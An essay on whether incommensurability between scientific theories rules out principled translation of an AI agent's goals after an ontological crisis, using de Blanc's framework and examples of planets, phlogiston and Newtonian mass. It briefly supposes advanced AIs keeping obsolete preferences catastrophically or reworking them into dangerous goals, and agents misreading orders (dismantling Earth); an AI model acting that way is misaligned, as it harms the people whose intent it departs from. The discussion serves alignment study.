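# Whether incommensurability rules out principled translation of AI goals into new ontologies

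## What an ontological crisis is and what incommensurability claims

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to a model of the world that it no longer believes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, the region's temperature depends on the movement of its atoms, so the goal is ultimately about moving atoms. The agent then adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are neither clearly defined nor fundamental, and its new model may not mention them at all. The agent can now predict the world better, but it has no rule for telling which of the predicted states it should bring about.

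In 1962 the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that some changes of theory leave old terms without an exact equivalent in the new theory, and they called such theories incommensurable. If they were right, an agent that replaces its theory of physics might have no correct way to restate its goal, and what it pursued afterwards would depend on chance or on its designers' taste. Neither man was writing about artificial agents, so applying their work to goals extends it, and few authors have tried to do this.

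Humans go through something similar. LessWrong, an online forum with a reference wiki, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that motives rooted in the old view of life have become obsolete or even meaningless. It lists several possible outcomes for an advanced AI, without arguing which is most likely. The AI might keep using its old preferences, with catastrophic results in the worst case. It might lose all ability to understand the world and so pose no threat, or it might rework its preferences into something dangerous.

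### Goals, ontologies and mappings

In this literature, an ontology is the set of states, things and properties an agent uses to model the world. De Blanc assumes that a goal is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the ontology a number, higher for states the agent should prefer.

The crisis arises because a capable agent may need an ontology that its programmers don't understand. To write a utility function by hand, programmers assign numbers to the ontology's states, which they can do only if they understand it. They understand an ontology they designed themselves, but may not understand one that the agent has worked out from experience. De Blanc observes that an agent permanently confined to its designers' ontology is not very powerful, so he considers an agent that starts with an ontology its programmers understand and later replaces it.

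The programmers' utility function U assigns a number to each state of the old ontology, O₀. The agent now believes a new ontology, O₁, whose states U cannot take as input. De Blanc looks for a mapping φ (phi) that takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to a probability distribution over the states of O₀ where no single state fits. The agent then scores a new state by applying φ to it and U to the result. This combined rule, written U∘φ and called the composition of U with φ, assigns numbers to states of O₁, so it is a utility function on the new ontology. It is the translated goal.

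The mapping runs from new to old because an agent choosing among plans needs a score for every state it now thinks possible. A mapping from old to new would leave a new state without a score if no old state mapped to it, and would give it conflicting scores if a good old state and a bad one both mapped to it.

A small example, not one of de Blanc's, illustrates the calculation. Suppose the temperature agent's old ontology has three states of the region (too cold, in range, too hot), and U assigns them the values 0, 1 and 0. The new ontology has four states, A to D. Each row below gives the probabilities that φ assigns to the old states, and the translated score is the average of U weighted by those probabilities.

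| New state | Too cold | In range | Too hot | Translated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The arithmetic doesn't determine this choice of φ, though. Even without probabilities, there are 3⁴ = 81 ways to map the four new states to the three old ones, and each yields a well-defined utility function. One maps D to "in range" and everything else to "too hot", and an agent that used it would try to bring about state D. An agent in a crisis therefore needs a reason to prefer one mapping over the others. De Blanc looks for that reason in the structure of the two models, and proposes an algorithm that searches for the mapping under which each model best simulates the other.

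### The strong and the weak thesis

"Incommensurable" means "having no common measure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces the idea to Euclid. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Kuhn and Feyerabend borrowed the word, and two decades later Kuhn's *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) restated what their views had in common. Both had wanted to show that the meanings of terms such as "force" and "mass", or "element" and "compound", often change with the theory, and had concluded that when they do, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Kuhn added that Feyerabend's claims had been more sweeping than his own.

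When not all the terms can be defined, the failure may affect every term or only a handful. This difference matters a lot for an agent that has a goal to carry over.

*Strong incommensurability* is the thesis that a theory's terms get their meaning from the whole theory, so a change of theory changes the meaning of every term and none can be translated. The nearest source is Feyerabend's 1962 essay *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*. He held that when a wider theory supersedes a comprehensive older one, the result is "a complete replacement of the ontology", and every descriptive term that scientists keep using changes its meaning. For example, he argued that the temperature of classical thermodynamics has no exact counterpart in the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules. De Blanc also uses temperature as an example, though he does not cite Feyerabend.

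Even Feyerabend limited the incommensurability thesis to universal theories, such as Newton's mechanics or quantum theory, and did not count the move from Ptolemy's astronomy to Copernicus's as a case of it. He also accepted that two incommensurable theories can agree on measured values over some range of situations. That range, in which the old and new theories give practically the same predictions, is their *shared domain*. For instance, measurements of classical and relativistic mass give the same values there, although Feyerabend held that they are measurements of different things.

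*Weak incommensurability* is the thesis that only a small cluster of interdefined terms resists translation, while most terms keep their meaning. Kuhn defended this version in 1983, calling it local incommensurability. His example was eighteenth-century chemistry, in which "phlogiston", the substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off, formed a cluster with "element" and "principle". Students had to learn these words together, and modern chemistry has no equivalent for them, though it kept much of the other vocabulary.

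Kuhn said he had always meant incommensurability to be local, but scholars disagree about whether he had. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, answers that this was far from obvious in the 1962 book, and distinguishes early, transitional and late positions in Kuhn's work. McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn was right. This dispute doesn't affect the question about AI goals, because each version of the thesis can be judged on its merits regardless of who held it or when.

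The theses put different goals at risk. If the strong thesis is true of a change of theory, no goal stated in the old theory's terms can be restated exactly in the new theory's. If just the weak thesis is true, only goals that use a term from the cluster are at risk. An eighteenth-century chemist who wanted to remove phlogiston from the air in a jar would have had to rethink that goal after the chemical revolution, but one who wanted a candle to keep burning in the jar would not have. Some ontological crises involve no incommensurability. De Blanc tests his algorithm on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four locations and then learns that there are five, which doesn't change the meaning of "corridor" or "location".

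In 1962 Kuhn also argued that a scientific revolution changes the problems and standards by which scientists judge theories, so that no neutral rule settles which theory is better. Commentators now call this methodological incommensurability. It matters a good deal for how an agent should come to believe a new theory. But an ontological crisis begins once the agent already believes the theory, and the problem from then on is about meaning.

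Kuhn repeatedly denied that incommensurable theories cannot be compared. In a 1976 passage that Sankey quotes, he notes that the hypotenuse of an isosceles right triangle is incommensurable with its side, yet the two can be compared to any degree of precision. If the side is one metre, the hypotenuse is 1.414 metres to the nearest millimetre. The two lengths lack only a common unit that measures both exactly. Kuhn also said, however, that incommensurable theories do not allow a "point-by-point" comparison, and the philosopher Harvey Siegel objected that this amounts to saying that they both can and cannot be compared. Sankey replies that two statements with different meanings may still be about the same things, and so may conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of astronomers, who could directly compare the planetary positions that Ptolemy's theory predicted with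 those that followed from Copernicus's.

This is encouraging for goal translation but does not settle whether it is possible. We can compare two theories if they bear on some of the same observations. An agent needs more, because it has to score every state its plans might lead to, including states far from anything the old theory was tested on.

Philosophers also use "incommensurable" for values that cannot be ranked against each other, which is a separate subject.

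### How a translation can fail

There are many mappings between any two ontologies, so a mapping is a candidate translation of a goal only if it has some claim to preserve what the goal was about. Sometimes no mapping does. For example, a person who wanted above all to please God may come to believe that there is no God. As this person now sees it, no state of the world comes closer to the old aim than any other.

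In other cases, several candidates fit equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that translation between human languages is always like this. Translation manuals can disagree with each other while all fitting everything that speakers are disposed to say. Sankey distinguishes Quine's view, that there are many good translations and no fact makes one of them correct, from Kuhn's view that no translation is exact.

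The temperature agent could face a problem like Quine's (the physics here is standard, but the example is not de Blanc's). In classical physics, temperature can be described either as what evens out when bodies exchange heat or as a quantity proportional to the average energy of motion of the particles, and the two descriptions agree. In quantum theory they can disagree. The free electrons in a block of copper at room temperature have an average energy of motion that the classical formula would equate with tens of thousands of degrees, yet the block is cool to the touch. If the programmers had only ever told the agent which vessels of air were at the right temperature, both descriptions would fit everything they had told it.

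Finally, a right candidate may exist but the agent may be unable to find it. Kuhn took this view of reference. He thought there is an answer to what a foreign or outdated term refers to, but that it is very hard to discover and one may never be certain of having it. For an agent, the obstacle may simply be computation. De Blanc says his own method is not tractable for large ontologies.

The remedy depends on which of these problems an agent has. More evidence or computing power may help when the right candidate exists but is hidden. Neither will produce a candidate when there is none, or distinguish between candidates that agree on all possible evidence.

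When no exact translation exists, there may be several inexact ones to choose from, and the Kuhnian problem then becomes closer to a Quinean one. Kuhn, writing about translators rather than goals, remarked that the best compromise for one purpose may not be the best for another. A goal usually has a purpose behind it, and that purpose may favour one compromise over the rest.

### When a translation is principled

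A translation is *underdetermined*, as the term is used here, when several candidates fit all the evidence and all the old judgements equally well. It is *arbitrary* when no reason favours it over its rivals. The two are easy to confuse, but the distinction is important.

In the copper case the translation is underdetermined, because the programmers' judgements about air are consistent with both heat exchange and energy of motion, but it is hardly arbitrary. If they wanted the temperature held steady so that a sample in the region would not spoil, they cared about heat exchange, since heat flowing into the sample is what spoils it. That is a reason to choose heat exchange, even though no earlier judgement contained it. By contrast, suppose an agent's goal is to keep a parcel in the middle one of three identical lockers, and it discovers that the row has four. Favouring the second locker over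 the third would be arbitrary, because the row looks the same from either end, though giving both the same score would not be. So showing that several translations fit a goal does not by itself show that the choice among them is arbitrary.

A translation is *principled* if it rests on reasons that do not depend on labels, keeps the old judgements that were clear, and marks the cases where it gives no answer.

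The test about labels adapts de Blanc's requirement that φ should depend on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the agent's new physics contains a quantity called "temperature", the name alone is no reason to aim at it. Feyerabend would have agreed, since he expected old words to survive with new meanings. The test is looser than de Blanc's requirement, however, because it also allows reasons drawn from the purpose of the goal.

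The clear old judgements are those that nobody would revise on learning the new theory. Most lie in the shared domain. For example, a nursery at 20 degrees is comfortable, whatever atoms turn out to be. De Blanc has a similar requirement, but it constrains the mapping rather than the judgements: φ should match the states of two models one to one if the models have the same structure, and nearly so if they have nearly the same structure.

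De Blanc's paper does not require a translation to mark its own gaps, and his formalism makes it awkward to do so. His φ assigns every new state a full probability distribution over old states, so every new state gets a score, even one for which the old goal gives no guidance. If the probabilities are spread evenly over the three states in the table above, the score is one third. The agent would treat that number like any other, though it reflects only ignorance. A translation that marked its gaps would leave the score blank, and the agent or its overseers would then know that they had a question to decide.

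These tests are only minimum requirements. A translation could pass them by scoring only a few familiar cases, and it would then be of little use to an agent that has to plan. Two rival translations might also both pass, and the tests would not settle which one to use.

One could take three positions on whether a goal can survive a deep change of ontology. The first and most pessimistic is that translation is arbitrary, because the new theory keeps nothing that could favour one candidate translation over another. The second is that partial continuity is enough, because enough terms, things or predictions carry over to give an agent good reasons for its choice. The third is that no translation is needed, because designers can define the goal in terms of something that does not change with the agent's theories. The simplest example is the agent's sensory inputs, an option de Blanc considers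 and finds unsatisfactory.

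## The case that any translation is arbitrary

The pessimist's best support comes from strong incommensurability. The argument below draws on Feyerabend, Kuhn and Quine, but none of them made it.

1. The meanings of a goal's terms determine what the goal is about.
2. The old theory as a whole determines the meanings of those terms.
3. If the new theory is true, the old terms either apply to nothing or group things in a way that matches no kind in the new theory.
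4. Only sameness of meaning could make one mapping between the two ontologies better than another.
5. So no mapping is better than any other, and whoever picks one is making a stipulation, much as a country does when it decides which side of the road to drive on.

Feyerabend and Kuhn did not need to state premise 4, because they were asking whether exact translations exist. An argument about goals does need it, because even when no new term means exactly what the old one did, one can be a better substitute than another, and then the choice between them is not arbitrary.

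### Where the premises come from

Premise 2 expresses holism about meaning, and Papineau (1996) lays out a short argument for it. A theoretical term gets its meaning from the theoretical assumptions that contain it. But there is no sharp line between assumptions that define the term and assumptions that state facts about it. For example, "force equals mass times acceleration" could be read as a definition of force or as a discovery about it. So all the assumptions that contain the term contribute equally to its meaning, and a scientist who gives up any of them changes what the term means.

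Feyerabend applied holism even to the words people use to report what they see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example, "The ball fell down". He thought this means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place on an Aristotelian theory, and that gravity pulled it towards the Earth's centre of mass on Newton's. If he was right, even "catch the ball before it falls" would need translating after a change of physical theory. But an agent would put its gripper in the same place under either theory, which suggests that the instruction never depended on the part of the meaning that changed.

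Feyerabend is also the source of the idea that old terms apply to nothing. In 1965 he wrote that on the new theory "all the concepts of the preceding theory have zero extension" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A term's extension is the set of things it applies to. One of his examples was impetus, the inner force that medieval physicists thought a ball got from its thrower and needed to keep moving. Newton's mechanics has no such force, because a moving ball needs nothing to keep it going. Sankey reports in *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis* that Feyerabend argued nobody can define impetus in Newton's terms. Newton's mechanics does include momentum (mass times velocity), which looks like an obvious substitute, but even the modest hypothesis that impetus always accompanies momentum conflicts with Newton's physics, because in that physics impetus doesn't exist.

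Suppose an agent's goal is to preserve a ball's impetus. Its designers could tell it to preserve momentum instead, but on Feyerabend's view they could not defend this change as a discovery about where impetus occurs. He also held that people may use the concepts of two incommensurable theories on different occasions but never in the same argument. A mapping from new states to old ones seems to break this rule by design.

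Feyerabend's rule makes the mapping harder to justify, but does not stop an agent from using one. An agent can use a mapping for scoring without assuming that impetus exists. The mapping only gives each new state a place in the old ranking, and the agent can then plan in the new vocabulary alone.

Kuhn's work supports the milder half of premise 3, on which the old terms still apply to something but cut across the new kinds. In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) restricted incommensurability to kind terms, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet". According to his *no-overlap principle*, no two kind terms may share members unless one kind contains the other, as "animal" contains "dog". No dogs are also cats, for example, and if people found one that was, they would have to redraw part of their classification rather than just add a word. Similarly, when two theories sort the same things into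 kinds that cross, someone who uses one theory's classification cannot borrow a kind term from the other, because it would overlap with a term already in place. After a change of theory, an agent's ontology may therefore be unable to include the kind its goal mentions, even though every member of that kind still exists.

Quine's *indeterminacy of translation* also supports the conclusion, and it doesn't depend on a change of theory. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing can't distinguish these meanings, because wherever one of these things is present, so are the others. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and could rescue any guess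 about "gavagai" by adjusting that translation. Rival translation manuals can therefore fit the same speakers equally well. *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation* (Kindi, 2017) notes that Quine thought it would make no real difference if the linguist became bilingual. If so, an agent that remembers its old theory perfectly would be no better placed to choose a translation.

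Quine's translation manuals can disagree about a goal only on outcomes where no speaker would have a view. They may seem to disagree more widely. Suppose an agent has to produce as many gavagai as it can from a fixed supply of carrots. If it counts rabbits, it will breed many short-lived ones, but if it counts rabbit stages, a few long-lived rabbits will score just as highly. However, the manuals have to fit everything speakers are disposed to say, including which of two hutches they would say held more gavagai, so any two manuals that pass this test will rank the hutches in the same way. An agent that can change the world in unfamiliar ways may face many outcomes on which speakers would have no view, but everyday cases are not among them.

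### An agent told to visit every planet

Kuhn used "planet" to illustrate the no-overlap principle. The word is a kind term in both Ptolemy's and Copernicus's astronomy, and the two kinds share members without either containing the other. In Ptolemy's system, seven planets circle the Earth, including the Sun and the Moon. In Copernicus's system there are six planets, because the Earth is a planet, the Sun is a star and the Moon is a satellite.

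Suppose, going beyond Kuhn's own examples, that Ptolemaic astronomers build an agent and tell it to visit every planet, and that the agent later adopts the Copernican model. It could translate its goal in at least four ways.

| Translation | Bodies to visit | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old list | Moon, Mercury, Venus, Sun, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | 7 |
| Adopt the new kind | Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | 6 |
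| Take the overlap | Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | 5 |
| Take the union | Moon, Mercury, Venus, Sun, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | 8 |

All four goals include the five bodies that both systems count as planets. If the agent decides separately about the Earth, the Sun and the Moon, it has 2³ = 8 goals to choose from. Learning more astronomy won't help it choose, because it could know the position and composition of all eight bodies and still not know which to visit.

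Some considerations do bear on the choice, however. The weakest is the name. Copernicans still call their six bodies planets, but this supports adopting the new kind only if labels count as reasons. Labels can also mislead badly. If the astronomers had told the agent to dismantle every planet for raw materials, they would have understood the order to exclude the Earth. An agent that adopted the new kind would dismantle the Earth too, which the astronomers could hardly have wanted.

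The old judgements support visiting the five shared bodies, since nobody who learned Copernicus's theory would stop calling Mars a planet. The judgements are less clear about the Sun. The astronomers would once have told the agent without hesitation to visit it, but they would have said so because they believed the Sun was a planet, and they no longer believe that.

Practical facts narrow the choice further. An agent built on Earth has already been there, so whether the Earth counts makes no difference to its plans. It only has to decide about the Sun and the Moon. If it could visit both easily and safely, it could satisfy all eight goals and would not need to choose. But a trip to the Sun would probably destroy it.

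The purpose of the instruction could settle which translation to use. If the astronomers wanted to know what the lights wandering among the fixed stars are, they had a reason to care about all seven bodies, and they still have it after Copernicus. If they wanted to study the bodies that circle the centre of the system, the new list should exclude the Sun and the Moon and include the Earth. Either purpose would be a good reason for a particular translation, although neither would make the old and new terms mean the same. This counts directly against premise 4. But if the astronomers died without telling anyone what the visits were for, the agent might have no reason to include or exclude the Sun.

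### Could a scheme be wholly untranslatable?

The example of the planets shows that there can be reasons for a goal even when its terms resist translation. A more radical objection is that the idea of a complete failure of translation makes no sense. The philosopher Davidson (1973) argued for this in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. He treated conceptual schemes as languages, so that two people have different schemes only if they cannot translate each other's languages. He then argued that to recognise some activity as speech, we have to credit the speakers with many detailed beliefs and intentions, and it seems unlikely that we could do so without translating their words. Any evidence that we could not interpret the activity at all would therefore also be evidence that it was not speech.

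Davidson admitted that this argument is too quick, because it comes close to making translatability part of the definition of a language. He therefore looked for another criterion for a conceptual scheme. The usual suggestion is that a scheme organises experience or fits the evidence, but he argued that neither idea is clear enough to identify a scheme that we cannot translate.

Davidson also considered a chain of translations, in which we could translate Saturnian and the Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but we could not translate Plutonian ourselves. To know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian, we would have to trust our own translation of what the Saturnian told us, and the claim that Plutonian is beyond us would give us reason to doubt that translation. Davidson's best-known example is Kuhn, who used the language of scientists after a revolution to describe how scientists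 thought before it.

If Davidson is right, nobody can coherently claim that a theory we understand shares no meanings with ours. That would rule out strong incommensurability for Ptolemy and Copernicus, and for any theory that an agent can still describe after giving it up. Denson's *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* summarises Davidson's separate treatment of partial failures of translation. An interpreter must first assume that the speakers share most of the interpreter's beliefs, and can make sense of a local difference only against that background. For example, historians can say exactly where Ptolemy and Copernicus disagree about the meaning of "planet" because both systems include Mars, the Sun and the Moon. But this common ground does not settle whether the agent should visit the Sun.

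Davidson's argument extends naturally to AI. An AI system that predicts what people will say and do must keep track of many of the distinctions people draw. Without any grasp of human concepts, it could not learn chemistry from textbooks or negotiate with anyone. So a system that can use human knowledge can probably also represent what its designers meant. The agent in the planets example could work out which bodies a Ptolemaic astronomer would call planets, whatever its own theory. This is a good reason to doubt that the old goal becomes unintelligible. It is less reassuring about what the agent will do, since a system can predict how people use a word without making the word's meaning part of its goal.

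In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers of language Cappelen and Dever (2024) reply to Davidson with AI systems in mind. They discuss how humans might interpret an AI's outputs rather than how an AI might interpret a human goal, but the obstacles are similar. They accept for the sake of argument the method of *radical translation*, in which an interpreter starts with no dictionary and works from what speakers do and say. They argue that this method may still produce no translation, because we might recognise that a system is sorting things intelligently and yet find that none of our categories sorts them the same way. In their example, an AI searches hospital records, weather reports and traffic data to explain why lifespans in a community are falling, and it identifies a factor that no predicate in our language, simple or complex, picks out.

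This shows that translation can fail for a particular category, but not that it can fail totally, which is the idea Davidson attacked. We know what question the system was answering and that its answer is a category. Cappelen and Dever themselves say that we might learn the category from examples, or find one of our own that is similar enough.

Their more fundamental reason is that radical translation works by crediting the speaker with beliefs, desires, knowledge or rational action, and an AI may have none of these. They expect this to be true of familiar systems, which they think have nothing like desires. The objection is weaker for an agent in an ontological crisis, which by definition has a model that makes predictions and a goal that ranks outcomes. An interpreter can treat these as something like beliefs and desires.

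However, an AI's model may escape Davidson's argument for another reason, which Cappelen and Dever do not give. Davidson doubted that anyone could identify a scheme without translating it. Engineers can measure how well a model predicts raw sensor readings without interpreting its internal states, so they could have good evidence that a system models the world very well without understanding anything about how it does so. Davidson's argument works best for languages, but de Blanc's ontologies are models, which people may never have put into words.

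The same difference is central to a recent exchange about large language models. M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher of computation, had argued that such a model builds a self-contained world from text. Denson objects, following Davidson, that we can notice a language model's mistakes only because we take most of its output to be about the same objects we talk about. But he applies this only to the words a model produces. He argues that there is no translation between those words and the numerical vectors inside the model, and so none that could fail. If he is right, we can't rely on Davidson's argument when engineers have to locate a goal in a model's internal workings.

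Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, replies that Davidson misrepresented his targets, because Kuhn's incommensurability is local and Feyerabend thought people could overcome translation difficulties through practice. This is fair to the later Kuhn but fits less well with Feyerabend's statement that all the old concepts have zero extension. Davidson's argument does not refute the claim that a few local terms are incommensurable, but that claim also puts far fewer AI goals at risk.

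### What is left if meaning is only partly holistic

The pessimist's argument works only if the whole of the old theory fixes the meaning of each term. If only part of the theory does so, premise 2 is false. For example, what a Copernican can apply "planet" to depends on how much of Ptolemy's theory was part of its meaning. If it meant "body that wanders among the fixed stars", it applies to all seven bodies on the old list. If it meant "wandering body that circles the Earth", it applies only to the Moon. If its meaning included the whole system of circles by which Ptolemy explained the motions, it applies to nothing, as Feyerabend would have expected. The term applies to nothing in that last case because its meaning includes so much theory, and the pessimist has to show that it really did include all of it.

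Papineau describes several ways of resisting holism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that a term's role in a theory determines its meaning, and his fellow philosopher Michael Devitt looked for a sharp line between the assumptions that fix a term's meaning and the rest. Papineau prefers the view that theoretical terms have imprecise definitions and that the imprecision is harmless. It probably is harmless to working astronomers, who can predict where Mars will be without deciding whether "circles the Earth" was part of the definition of "planet". But an agent that has to visit every planet could have seven journeys to make, or one, or none, depending on which assumptions count as part of the definition.

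Some philosophers would also reject premise 1. Sankey takes up Israel Scheffler's 1967 point that a term's sense (the way it describes something) can change while its reference (what it picks out) stays the same. Ptolemy and Copernicus described Mars very differently, but both were talking about Mars. If a goal is about what its terms refer to, an agent told to visit Mars has nothing to translate. Paul Hoyningen-Huene and Eric Oberheim, who defend incommensurability, object that this reply assumes the realism about reference that Kuhn and Feyerabend questioned. But the agent already believes the new theory, so it can use that theory to work out what the old words picked out, without judging between the two theories from neutral ground.

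Reference doesn't settle every case, though. Sankey notes that whether reference changes with theory depends on whether descriptions, causal connections or some mixture of the two determine it. If the description "wandering light" fixed the reference of "planet", the term picked out seven bodies. But perhaps people fixed it by pointing at examples and meaning whatever kind most of them belonged to. Five of the seven examples turned out to belong to Copernicus's kind, so on that account "planet" had always referred to the six Copernican planets, and astronomers had been wrong about the Sun and the Moon. Two respectable theories of reference therefore support two different translations in the table for the planet agent.

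The no-overlap principle doesn't prevent a goal from being translated, because a utility function doesn't have to be about kinds. Kuhn borrowed an example from the linguist John Lyons. French has no single statement that is true in just the situations where "the cat sat on the mat" is true, because French divides floor coverings differently, into *tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette* and so on. Yet in each particular case there is a French statement that refers to the same situation. A mapping needs only these case-by-case matches. The Copernican agent can visit the seven bodies on a list even if its new astronomy has no kind that contains just those seven. But if the agent can use any list, it has many to choose from.

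Kindi offers a way of choosing that does not depend on shared meaning. She accepts incommensurability, but she has someone fluent in both languages decide each case and take responsibility for the choice. A translator may replace a joke with a different joke that works in the new language. The choice isn't arbitrary, because some replacements are plainly better than others, but no manual or general rule produces it. So the planet agent's designers can make sensible decisions about the Sun and the Moon, but an agent that plans on its own needs a mapping that covers states they have never considered, and on Kindi's view no general rule could supply one.

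A translation can fail in three ways. It can lack any candidate, but only if the goal's central terms turn out to apply to nothing, as "phlogiston" did, and most goals are not like that. A right candidate may exist that the agent can't find, but this doesn't support the pessimist, who denies that there is a right candidate. The remaining problem is underdetermination, where several candidates fit the goal equally well. This doesn't require strong incommensurability, since a single term that splits in two, as "planet" did, is enough. Whether the choice between candidates is arbitrary then depends on whether the goal had a purpose and whether the agent can find out what it was.

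## The case that partial continuity leaves a defensible translation

The pessimist's argument works only if the whole of the old theory fails at once. If incommensurability is only weak, as Kuhn held in 1983, most of the old vocabulary survives, and an agent may be able to use it to choose between translations.

An argument about goals can start from there, though Kuhn did not make it. An old theory and its successor usually agree over some shared domain, since few people would have believed the old theory if it had predicted nothing well. Designers form their goals mostly from experience of that domain. After the theory changes, the agent can still describe the situations its designers judged and makes the same predictions about them, so it has no reason to revise those judgements. It needs new guidance only for situations outside the shared domain.

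If an agent's goal contains a term that has not survived, the surviving terms, however many there are, help only if the agent can use them to pick out what the goal was about. Kuhn allowed that this is sometimes possible. Sankey reports that Kuhn accepted that modern chemists can specify various applications of "phlogiston" and related terms in their own language, but denied that this amounts to translation. Such a specification may be enough to carry a goal into a new ontology.

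### Dephlogisticated air

In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated a red powder, now called mercury oxide, and collected a gas in which a candle burned with unusual vigour. He believed that a flame gives off a substance called phlogiston and goes out when the air around it can absorb no more. He therefore concluded that the gas was air with its phlogiston removed, and gave the name "dephlogisticated air" to what we now call oxygen.

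Suppose Priestley puts an agent in charge of a sealed chamber with the instruction "keep this air dephlogisticated", and the agent later adopts modern chemistry. A word-by-word translation of the instruction gives every state of the chamber the same score, so the agent has no reason to do anything. If "dephlogisticated" means "containing no phlogiston", every chamber qualifies, including one full of smoke. If it means "having lost its phlogiston", no chamber qualifies, because phlogiston never existed.

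The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed an account of reference that avoids this. He first defended it in 1978, using Priestley as his example, and *Genes* (Kitcher 1982) sets it out again. He denies that a scientific term must refer to the same thing every time someone uses it. Each use goes back to an event that connected the term to the world. In some of these events a speaker meant a thing they were in contact with, and in others a speaker meant whatever fits a certain description. The right account of what someone referred to is the one that best explains why they said what they did, assuming that their beliefs and desires fit together much as ours do.

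When Priestley described how a candle burned in dephlogisticated air, he was talking about oxygen, because the best explanation of his description traces back to the gas in his apparatus. But if he defined dephlogisticated air as whatever remains when phlogiston has left the air, the term in that use referred to nothing, because phlogiston doesn't exist.

Kitcher illustrates the difference between the two kinds of use by imagining scientists talking to themselves about a description they have introduced. One would abandon the description if it turned out not to fit a natural kind, and another would keep it regardless. Designers can ask which they would do with the description of a goal. If Priestley wanted the chamber to contain more of the gas he had collected, he could drop his theory about the gas and keep the goal. If he wanted an absence of phlogiston for its own sake, every chamber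 already met the goal, because phlogiston does not exist. He much more likely wanted the gas, since his interest in phlogiston came from what it was supposed to do to flames and animals.

The agent should therefore keep the chamber rich in oxygen. It can keep candles out, grow plants in the light, and add gas from heated mercury oxide. Priestley could have recommended each of these, though he would have explained them in terms of phlogiston. The two chemistries covered many of the same phenomena. According to *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Kitcher accepts that neither theory clearly fitted the evidence better at first. In his view, the phlogiston theories failed because of new evidence from the 1780s, especially weight measurements showing that burning bodies take something in.

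This translation works for the phrase "dephlogisticated air" but not for the word "dephlogisticated". *Reference, natural kinds and elements* notes that the phrase matched other names for oxygen almost exactly, while the word had no counterpart in the new chemistry. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* identifies Priestley's "nitrous air" as nitric oxide, which has one oxygen atom for each nitrogen atom, and his "dephlogisticated nitrous air" as nitrous oxide, which has one for every two. Nitrous air therefore becomes dephlogisticated by losing oxygen, whereas ordinary air does so by gaining it. An agent that had learned that "dephlogisticated" means "richer in oxygen" would get an instruction about nitrous air backwards, so it has to work out separately what each phrase refers to.

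Nitrous oxide also shows where even the good translation becomes uncertain. A candle burns in it, but a mouse suffocates. Priestley might have accepted it as a substitute for oxygen if he had wanted the chamber for experiments on flames, but he would not have if he had wanted to keep animals there. The instruction covers both uses as long as the chamber contains ordinary air in which only the amount of oxygen varies.

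An agent with a poor theory of reference could do harm. *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* (Hao) reviews objections to both of the usual theories. If descriptions fix reference, it is hard to explain how scientists with false theories managed to refer to anything. If causes alone fix it, reference becomes too easy and never fails. For example, if "phlogiston" refers to whatever is chiefly responsible for burning, it refers to oxygen. An agent told to remove phlogiston from the chamber would then pump out the oxygen and put out the candle, which is the opposite of the goal.

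Kitcher's account has its own weakness, which Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, calls the retrospection problem. Interpreters choose with hindsight which beliefs fixed a term's reference, but the people who used the term made no such choice. Priestley did not distinguish the gas in his apparatus from air without phlogiston, because he thought they were the same thing. This is a serious objection if we want to know what he meant in 1775. It is less serious for the agent, which needs hindsight to work out what he would have wanted if he had learned that phlogiston does not exist. Asking him might not have settled that question, however, as he was still defending phlogiston when he died in 1804.

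### Newton's mass and its two successors

Phlogiston chemistry left "dephlogisticated air" with one obvious successor. Newton's "mass" has at least two in Einstein's theory of relativity. A body's *rest mass*, m₀, is the same for every observer. Its *relativistic mass*, M, grows with its speed v:

M = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here c is the speed of light. At 0.6c the square root is 0.8, so the relativistic mass is 1.25 times the rest mass.

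Newtonian physicists believed both that a body's mass is the same for everyone who measures it and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In relativity, the first belief is true of rest mass and the second of relativistic mass, and no quantity makes both true. Hartry Field concluded in 1973 that there is no fact about which of the two Newtonians were referring to. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view was that the word "mass" partially referred to both, which is called partial denotation. A sentence containing such a term is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and neither if the readings disagree.

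This rule suits goals well. Suppose an agent controls the dock of a space station and has orders from Newtonian designers to admit no container with a mass above 1,100 kilograms. If a container with a rest mass of 1,000 kilograms arrives at 250 metres per second, its relativistic mass is greater by less than a microgram, so the agent can admit it whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass. It can also refuse a container with a rest mass of 1,200 kilograms, which is over the limit at any speed. But if a container with a rest mass of 1,000 kilograms arrives at 0.6c, its relativistic mass is 1,250 kilograms, and the two readings give different answers. The agent can then report that its orders do not cover the case. It could not do so under a mapping like de Blanc's, which scores every state.

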